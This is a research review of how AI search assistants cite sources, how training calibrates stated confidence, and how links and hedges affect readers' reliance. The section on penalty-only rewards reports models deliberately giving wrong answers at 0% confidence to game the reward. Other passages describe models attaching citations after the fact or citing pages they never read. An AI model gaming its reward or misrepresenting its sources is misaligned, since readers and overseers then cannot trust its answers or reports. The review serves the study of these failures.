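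The figure for whole responses is higher because one unsupported statement makes a response fail. An answer with nine supported statements out of ten counts the same as an answer with none.

A much larger audit followed in 2026. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask each other about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. In March and April 2026 they put the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They retrieved as many of the cited pages as they could, and an AI judge rated 761,495 citations. "Verified misguidance" is their name for a citation that leads to a real page but may still mislead the reader. They looked for three types of failure:

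| Type of failure | What is wrong | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The page doesn't support the sentence, or has only a loose connection to it | 30.6% |
| Suitability | The type of source is wrong for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical claim | 27.1% |
| Alignment | The page's purpose conflicts with the question, such as an advertisement for a factual question | 5.1% |

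The models with the most faithful citations tended not to have the most suitable sources. GPT-5 had a suitability failure rate of 8.0%, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had failure rates of 30.1% on suitability and 12.3% on fidelity. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

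In medicine, law and finance, where mistakes can do the most harm, 38.3% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source, compared with 21.1% in other subjects.

Answers usually have several links, so most had at least one bad one, ranging from 71% of answers from Claude Haiku to 96% from a reasoning version of Grok.

Differences between companies need some caution because the method varied. For models from OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers checked roughly two sentences of the answer around each link, whereas Anthropic and Google supplied the relevant text in a structured form. Two sentences can include claims that the link was not meant to support, so the method may have made GPT-5 look less faithful compared with Claude Haiku.

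The 30.6% figure also leaves out an important kind of error, overstating the strength of the evidence. The judge rated fidelity on a five-point scale, and only the bottom two points counted as failures. A citation still passed if the answer dropped an important qualifier or presented a cautious claim as certain, for example by changing "may help" to "helps". The researchers report that such intermediate cases were uncommon.

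Biomedical research questions seem to be harder still. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three Chinese models gave to real papers and trial records. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. When a different AI model judged the citations, the share pointing to the wrong paper fell to 10.6%. The test used unsolved research questions, so a model may struggle to find a paper that fully supports any answer.

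Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found much lower rates using a narrower definition, which counted a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicted the answer. Their 225 test facts had all changed after the models' training, and 62 of them concerned US drug labels. When seven model configurations searched the same frozen set of results, between 1.0% and 9.4% of their answers cited a page that contradicted them.

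Many of these errors occurred because models often answered from the short extract in the search results without opening the page. Contradictory citations appeared in 6.4% of answers for which the model opened no page, compared with 2.3% when it opened a page and cited it. In its normal setting, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of its searches.

A reader who clicked the citation in an outdated answer would often have found the mistake. For questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers.

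We can't tell from these audits whether citations improved between 2025 and late 2026, because the audits used different questions and definitions. Citing a page that contradicts the claim is a much more serious failure than citing one that supports most of it. In all of the audits, a real, working link was weak evidence that the page supported the claim.

### When the page supports the sentence but still misleads

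In March 2020 a French team reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the coronavirus from patients' bodies faster than usual care. An assistant could write "A clinical study found that hydroxychloroquine helps clear the coronavirus" and link to the paper. The paper supports that sentence, so recall and precision would both be 100%.

But the French study had only 36 patients, and the researchers had not assigned them to treatment at random. The RECOVERY trial in Britain later randomly assigned more than 4,700 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or usual care. After 28 days, 27% of those on the drug had died, compared with 25% of those given usual care, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The journal that published the French study retracted it in December 2024.

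Checking the type of source would not catch this problem. *Verified Misguidance* gives peer-reviewed research the highest suitability score for a medical claim, whether it is a study of 36 people or a trial of thousands. Official pages get the same score, including the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. Telling these sources apart requires judging how certain the evidence is.

Models don't reliably notice retractions. According to a September 2025 post on a BMJ blog, researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. It never mentioned a retraction, and it described some of the papers as "world-leading". The researchers had not asked specifically about retractions, and an assistant that searches the web might do better. It could also look papers up in the Retraction Watch database, which has been free to use since 2023.

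Old pages cause a similar problem. On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's own website, but the article was out of date because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. PayPal is about the best source on who runs PayPal, but the reader also needed the article's date.

An accurate citation to an advertisement can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a clinic's page claims that stem cells improve the symptoms of autism, and an assistant repeats the claim and links to the page. The assistant could instead write, "A clinic that sells the treatment says it improves symptoms," which is just as faithful to the page and tells the reader who is making the claim.

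### Sources the model used and sources it added later

A cited page can support a sentence even if the assistant didn't use that page to write it. Assistants can write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and then look for pages to cite. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* and found a trade-off between how much of an answer had citations and how often those citations were correct. They also found that search quality mattered most for both methods.

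Even a model that writes its citations along with the text may choose them after settling on the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again.

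In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 145 of 1,123 cases, or 13%. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved in 3% of cases. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The test would probably have missed a difference smaller than about seven percentage points.

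A moved citation suggests that the model was matching words instead of reporting where its answer came from. The test is slightly unfair, because the added words give the altered passage some connection to the claim. It also used a small model, so the 13% may not apply to large commercial assistants. But according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by examining the inside of a model. They found that the model's decision to add a citation was separable from whether the passage was the source of the statement.

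Assistants may also use pages without citing them. Amani and colleagues broke answers into individual claims and checked each against the pages that the assistant had found. The links placed directly after claims supported 30–46% of them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the assistant had found but not cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any of the pages, and these claims scored lowest for accuracy. A match doesn't prove that the assistant took a claim from a page, but a clinic's website could plausibly influence an answer without appearing among its links.

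If readers only want to check a sentence, it matters little whether the assistant found the source before or after writing the sentence, because the order doesn't change whether the source supports the claim. The order matters more if readers take the links as a record of the research behind the answer, because an assistant that looks for support after writing a sentence may ignore pages that contradict it.

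Suppose researchers have tested an ineffective treatment in 20 trials. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. An assistant that has already written "this treatment works" could find that trial and link to it. The trial would be real and would support the sentence, but the answer would leave out the other 19.

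## Model confidence, how it differs from evidence strength and how it is trained

Links show where a claim comes from. An assistant can also state how likely its claim is to be right, as a percentage, a score out of ten or a word such as "probably". Readers can easily mistake this stated confidence for a rating of the evidence. Models tend to be overconfident without special training, and researchers have developed several ways to correct this.

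### Four combinations of confidence and evidence

A model can be sure or unsure of a statement regardless of how strong the research on the subject is. The confidence figures in this table are invented.

| Statement | Model confidence | Evidence on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer. | 99% | Strong |
| In the RECOVERY trial, 27% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days. | 55% | Strong |
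| The evidence that magnesium helps insomnia is weak. | 95% | Weak |
| Magnesium glycinate works better for sleep than citrate. | 30% | None found |

A model might have low confidence in the RECOVERY figure only because it recalls the trial poorly. One web search could raise its confidence to 99% without making the evidence on hydroxychloroquine any stronger. A new trial can also change the evidence on a treatment while the confidence of a model that finished training last year stays the same.

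In the third case the model is rightly sure, but only that nobody knows whether magnesium works.

### What "I'm 90% sure" leaves unclear

Suppose an assistant writes, "I'm 90% sure that magnesium will help you fall asleep." The number might be the chance that magnesium has any effect on average, the chance that it will work for this reader, or only the chance that the model has reported its sources correctly. The difference matters because the reader can look up a study to settle whether the model remembered it correctly, but that won't settle whether magnesium works if the studies themselves are weak.

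The right percentage also depends on how cautiously the sentence is worded. A model could rightly be 98% sure of the sentence "Magnesium may shorten the time that older adults with insomnia take to fall asleep", because "may" is GRADE's standard wording for low-certainty evidence. The model should be much less sure of the same sentence with "shortens" in place of "may shorten", although the evidence for both is the same two trials. If an answer shows a percentage after every sentence, a well-hedged claim about a doubtful treatment could therefore get a higher number than a plain claim about a good one.

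Even an accurate estimate of the chance that a treatment works doesn't show how much research the estimate is based on. A model could give a 50% chance both to a remedy that nobody has tested and to one that has had conflicting results in several large trials. A good new trial might move the first estimate to 10% or 90%, but would probably move the second much less.

Raters using *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring guide for medical answers, judge whether an answer's confidence is proportionate to the evidence in that case. Generic hedges such as "please consult a doctor" score poorly. According to the guide, judging a single answer this way doesn't establish calibration, which can only be measured over a set of predictions and outcomes.

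### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, compare each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

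A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. The first gives 70% confidence every time. The second gives 100% for five answers, all of them right, and 40% for the other five, of which two are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's scores help the reader decide which answers to check.

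The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, picks up this difference. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

*Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²*

A lower score is better. For the first model, each right answer adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the average over the ten answers is 0.21. For the second model, the five certain answers add nothing, the two right answers at 40% add 0.6² = 0.36 each, and the three wrong ones add 0.4² = 0.16 each. The average is 0.12.

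Another common measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The first model scores 0.5 and the second 0.86.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Models learn to solve hard problems largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a lucky guess the same 1 as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake the same 0 as "I don't know".

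Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

*reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²*

Correctness is 1 or 0, and the penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. This is how it works out for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right:

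| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | about 0.24 |

The average reward for 60% is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. In general, if the chance of being right is *p* and the stated confidence is *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*p* − *q*)². The second term disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so the accurate confidence gives the highest average reward. The remaining *p*² grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

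Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that many questions were hard to answer with confidence. They trained separate versions on maths problems.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, Wikipedia questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
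| Calibration error, Wikipedia questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error, maths | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Calibration error, six unfamiliar sets of questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The last row matters most for a general assistant, because people ask it about everything. RLCR more than halved the error there, to a level lower than the model's 0.40 before any of this training. But the RLCR-trained model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When it answered the same question several times, it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

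Instructions reduced calibration error much less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, its calibration error on the Wikipedia questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The reward needs its first part as well as the penalty. If only the penalty counted, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average even if the model stated exactly 60% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing.

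*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn this trick. Qwen 2.5 (3B) got 0.03% of easy maths problems right when trained with the penalty alone, compared with 95% after ordinary training.

Keeping the reward for correctness but doubling the penalty can also make a model less accurate. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its best average reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so it earns more than the model's best attempt on every question the model would probably get wrong. Accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest Wikipedia questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. It dropped almost to zero on one set of maths problems and barely changed on another. By the end of training, the model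 sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

Other researchers have found problems with training that starts from a model's stated confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model already produces, so it has little variation to learn from when a model nearly always states 95%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes training on examples first, to change the values the model starts from. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that stated confidence varies even between answers with the same meaning. Its method has the model answer each question several times, and rewards right answers for agreeing with the other attempts and wrong ones for disagreeing, so that the level of agreement can serve as the confidence in place of a stated number.

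### Long answers with many claims

A single confidence score suits a quiz answer better than a chat answer. If a chat answer makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, and the reader can't tell from either figure which claim to check. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two ways of combining the scores of separate claims, multiplying them and taking the lowest. Most researchers working on long answers try to show confidence for each claim separately.

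An early method, from Band, Li and colleagues' *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), judged a text by how well readers could forecast after reading it. They had Llama 2 7B, a small model now several generations old, write many paragraphs on the same topic. A larger model merged these into a summary that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the summary would name that band with about 90% confidence. They then trained Llama on the summaries, which taught it to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance".

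In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and another model, acting as the reader, used it to forecast the answer to a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 60% would give a reward of about −0.5, and 10% would give −2.3. Deliberate mistakes reduce the reward because they lower that probability.

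People and simulated readers made better calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from paragraphs written by a version of the model trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science exam questions, biomedical questions and biographies. Band and colleagues told the readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to people who depend entirely on the assistant.

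Calibration across many claims doesn't make any one paragraph reliable. In a sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, who was born in South Africa, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Band and colleagues also noticed that their models made more vague claims, which are easier to get right, and they think this partly explains a gain in accuracy on the biographies.

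### A score for each statement

*LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, a fact-checking model compares each sentence with Wikipedia or web pages and rates its accuracy on the same scale. The reward is highest when the two scores match and falls steeply when a false sentence has a high confidence score. This part of the reward does not penalize a false sentence with a low confidence score.

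Zhang and colleagues used two forms of training. In one, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. In the other, DPO, the model sees the same sentences twice, once with the fact-checker's scores and once with random wrong ones, and learns to prefer the first version. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on topics that people had raised with chatbots, and tested them on more of those topics, on biographies and on entries about a mixture of people, cities, films and companies. These are Llama's Brier scores when it rated sentences in a fixed text:

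| Method | Chatbot topics | Biographies | Mixed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.108 | 0.209 | 0.217 |
| LUQ, an earlier method that compares several sampled answers | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.113 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ, because it needs only one answer. The untrained model's confidence scores had almost no relation to which sentences were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.09), despite its respectable-looking 0.108 on chatbot topics. After training, the correlation was about 0.6.

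*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a newer method, CURE, which splits an answer into single claims and gives each a probability. Liu and Wang found that a single reward for both accuracy and calibration works badly in long answers. As the claims become more accurate, the model can most easily raise its reward by giving all of them high confidence. They therefore train accuracy and calibration separately. The model first learns from pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence, and then from a reward for accurate claims. This second step leaves the words and numbers that express confidence untouched. In use, the system drops claims below a chosen level of confidence and prints the confidence beside the rest.

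In biographies, 66% of CURE's claims were correct, compared with 46% for the original model and 47% for a competing method that rewards only factual quality. The results for calibration were mixed. On a set of general questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but in biographies the calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19, meaning that the confidence scores matched the claims' actual accuracy less closely.

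### Rewriting the answer afterwards

All of these methods change the model itself, which only someone with access to its internal settings can do. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, edit the finished answer instead:

1. Estimate the confidence. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times, and the estimate is the share of answers with the most common meaning.
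2. Correct the estimate with a formula fitted to questions with known answers. If answers at 90% have been right only 60% of the time, the formula lowers 90% to about 60%.
3. Look up phrases of matching strength, such as "I believe", in a list that records how confident each phrase makes a statement sound.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

The list gives each phrase a range of probabilities instead of one figure, because people read the same phrase differently.

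Yeh and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on five open models, using exam questions, reading comprehension and questions about common misconceptions. When they fitted the formula to questions from the same set, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%. The amount readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth fell by about 66% on two of the sets, but by only 22% on the exam questions. The readers in these tests were language models and the answers were short, so a long medical answer would be a much harder test.

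In medicine, the rewriting could conflict with the standard vocabulary for evidence. "Probably" in a GRADE sentence means moderate certainty of evidence, while in a rewritten answer it means the model is fairly likely to be right. Suppose a model writes, correctly, that magnesium "may" help older adults fall asleep sooner. Because the model is nearly always right about sentences like this, the system could strengthen "may" to "almost certainly", which would remove the only sign that the evidence is weak.

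### Does confidence follow the clinical evidence?

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (August 2026), Nazzal tested whether a model becomes less confident when it has weaker evidence about a patient. Nazzal generated 45 descriptions of invented patients with memory and thinking problems. For each one, the model chose between probable Alzheimer-type disease and the effects of depression, gave its confidence from 0 to 100, and indicated whether it needed more information. The descriptions varied in how much the evidence favoured one diagnosis (strongly, moderately or not at all) and in whether it was clear, conflicting or partly missing. Each description appeared in three formats, giving 135 trials.

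The main test used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The table gives its average confidence.

| What the evidence favours | Clear | Conflicting | Partly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer-type disease, strongly | 85% | 81% | 78% |
| Alzheimer-type disease, moderately | 85% | 73% | 69% |
| Neither | 70% | 71% | 64% |
| Depression, moderately | 81% | 76% | 71% |
| Depression, strongly | 85% | 83% | 75% |

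Confidence followed the evidence within a narrow range. It rose as the evidence moved further from an even balance, and missing clinical information lowered it by about 4.8 points. Conflict between the clues made no detectable difference once Nazzal adjusted for the overall strength of the evidence. Changing the question's wording to name the two diagnoses instead of labelling them A and B lowered confidence by 3.2 points, about two-thirds as much as missing information did.

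The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a right answer, but its average confidence was 78%, so its confidence was generally too low. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease was mixed with some conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Those nine trials came from three descriptions, so the exact size of this gap is unreliable. When the evidence favoured neither diagnosis, a confidence near 50% would have been reasonable. The model gave 64% to 71%, though it indicated every time that it needed more information.

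Nazzal also tried GPT-5.5, which got all 108 answers right with an average confidence of 79%. Its confidence still varied with the evidence. Since it made no mistakes, the test can't show whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) describes a language model that made predictions from tables of patient data. Its average confidence was 86% without worked examples in the prompt and 94% with them, and it was no lower when the model was wrong. For the 35 patients who were hardest for a conventional statistical model to classify, the language model was right 54% of the time, but its confidence was 93%. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) found that existing ways of estimating confidence were unstable as information accumulated during a consultation. A model's confidence may therefore follow the evidence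 in one medical task but not in another.

Training can tie a model's confidence more closely to the evidence it has. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models the same case with different parts of the record, such as the history alone or the history plus blood tests. They had each model answer several times from each version and counted how often it was right. They then trained the model so that, before it answered, the probability it gave to "answer now" rather than "seek more information" predicted that success rate. The method, SuffiCE, lowered Brier scores by up to 60% in tests of four models on two sets of medical cases and one set of general questions.

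SuffiCE lowered the Brier score of Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, from 0.219 to 0.105 on real emergency admissions for abdominal disease. A simple rescaling of the original confidence lowered it to 0.124, so most of the gain came from correcting the overall level of confidence. Rescaling can't change which cases get higher confidence, but SuffiCE improved this too, raising AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84.

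In Nazzal's study and SuffiCE, "evidence" means information about one patient, whereas GRADE's certainty of evidence concerns a body of studies. A model could be rightly confident in a diagnosis based on clear symptoms and scans even if no good trial has tested any treatment for it. Li and colleagues also count information as sufficient if the model can combine it with its prior knowledge to reach the right answer. A model that recognised a familiar exam case from the first line could be highly confident with almost no evidence about the patient.

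### What the rewards leave out

These methods reward a model for being right and for estimating how likely it is to be right, but not specifically for describing the studies behind a claim. In CURE's accuracy stage, each true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each false one subtracts 0.6. The sentence "only two small trials have tested this" would add 0.4, like any other true and relevant remark about magnesium. Band and colleagues' method would reward such a sentence if the reader's questions were about the evidence, but they used trivia questions.

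A model can therefore be well calibrated without ever mentioning what kind of evidence supports a claim. It could state a finding from two small trials and a finding from dozens of large trials in the same words, each with 90% confidence, and be right about nine in ten such claims.

Training on correctness also requires questions with known answers. Trivia, maths and exam questions have them, but whether magnesium glycinate works better than citrate has no known answer until someone runs the trial. This makes the claims that most need a warning the hardest to include in training. Researchers could use published evidence grades as the answer key instead, but the model would then learn to predict those grades rather than whether its answers are correct.

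Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near 0% when the necessary information is missing. For the question about glycinate, the first answer is better if it explains that no trial has compared the two. A guess of "glycinate" at 5% would suggest that the answer is known and the assistant failed to find it.

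## What links and confidence labels do to trust in AI answers

Accurate links and calibrated confidence help only if readers respond to them sensibly. Six studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested how people react to links, hedged wording, percentages and coloured highlighting in AI answers. Several measured only trust, and their results are hard to interpret because more trust is an improvement only when it is warranted.

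### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. A design that makes people more willing to accept every answer reduces underreliance but increases overreliance.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) show in *I'm Not Sure, But* how trust can do harm. In September 2023 they gave 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people would have to look up. Everyone could search the internet, and all but one group also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

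The system was no more accurate than a coin toss, but people who saw its plain answers agreed with it 81% of the time. People who never saw them reached the same answers 58% of the time. The group with AI help got 64% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the group without it, and still rated the system's trustworthiness 3.9 out of 5.

Researchers can measure reliance more directly if they record a person's own answer before showing the assistant's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with doctors, using two rates that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

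*relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the assistant's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the assistant was right*

*relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the assistant was wrong*

Ideally both rates would be 100%. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the assistant scores the reverse.

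### Links raise trust, even when they are wrong

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on links. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI search feature had given to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of the display. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings to measure trust.

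Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points, a very small effect but probably a real one (p = 0.03 in a check that reshuffled people between groups). When Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad link there made no significant difference either.

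This was a mild test of bad links, since most people would have had to click the right one to notice the problem. The result for the question about inflation is more worrying. Google's answer wrongly included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, although people could have spotted the mistake from the article's title.

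In March 2024, for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a website that returned short answers from ChatGPT. The answers had no links, one link or five. Some participants saw relevant links, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others saw unrelated links, taken at random from the answers to earlier participants' questions.

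People trusted answers more when they included links, even random ones, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five links raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, as the number of links explained less than 1% of the variation in trust ratings.

Participants could check a link by hovering over its number to see the web address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose links they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. When people checked random links, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random links may therefore stop increasing trust once people check them, but few people in the study did so.

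### How often people check the links

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked links in 9.8% of the answers that had them, and 58% of the people who saw links never checked one. Participants checked a link by holding a mouse over its number, which takes much less effort than opening a page and reading it.

Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and found that participants opened at least one link for 31% to 35% of the questions, depending on the group. But when asked what their answer was based on, participants ticked "your own reading of the linked sources" for 64% to 72% of the questions. Some had apparently read only the list of links. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

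This gap is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people about their own checking. The click rate may also be higher than in everyday use, because these participants had a task with right and wrong answers and had passed several attention checks. People asking about their own symptoms might check more often than study participants, or less often if they want a quick answer.

### Doctors and citations that seem to support the answer

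Chanda and colleagues studied people who did read the sources. They built CORA, an assistant that searches skin-disease guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them in its answers. In the main test, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own.

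The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Both reliance rates were close to 64%, but they varied greatly with how the doctors had judged the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: changed to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
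| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the fact needed to answer the question. The names of the guidelines and the textbook were hidden, so the doctors were responding to the text rather than to a famous title.

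The 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The comparison is also observational, because nobody randomly assigned supportive citations to some answers. The doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor whom the answer had already persuaded might have read them more generously. The study also didn't test a version without citations, so it can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations, the answers or thinking again.

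The table also shows that the doctors were too sceptical of CORA on average. In 219 decisions, either the doctor or CORA, but not both, was right at first. The doctors ended up right in 141 of these, but would have been right in 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer. Even in the 75 disagreements where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 50 times, yet the doctors usually kept their own answer. A warning that made them more suspicious of everything would have prevented some useful changes as well as some harmful ones.

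Judging the citations was still worthwhile. CORA answered 93% of questions correctly when most of the doctors who rated a question thought a citation supported the answer, and 66% otherwise. Supportive passages were so misleading when the answer was wrong because they usually accompanied correct answers.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues also tested hedged wording. In two groups, half of the system's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

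| Measure | Plain answers | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Compared with plain answers, "I'm not sure, but" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this is only weak evidence that the first person works better.

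Random hedges improved accuracy because people were agreeing far too often with a system that was wrong half the time. Almost anything that made them more careful would have helped. When the system was wrong, people in the first-person group answered 52% of questions correctly if it hedged and 44% if it did not. When the system was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%.

If these effects stayed the same, random hedges would stop improving readers' accuracy once an assistant was right about 74% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would lower readers' accuracy by about two percentage points. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact threshold is unreliable, but the results suggest why a fairly accurate assistant shouldn't hedge everything. It should mainly hedge answers that are likely to be wrong, which is the goal of the calibration methods.

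There was little sign that hedging some answers made the others seem more trustworthy, although warnings on some headlines did have that effect on unmarked ones. People agreed with 79.5% of unhedged answers when other answers had first-person hedges and 84.7% when the hedges were impersonal, compared with 80.9% when no answers had hedges.

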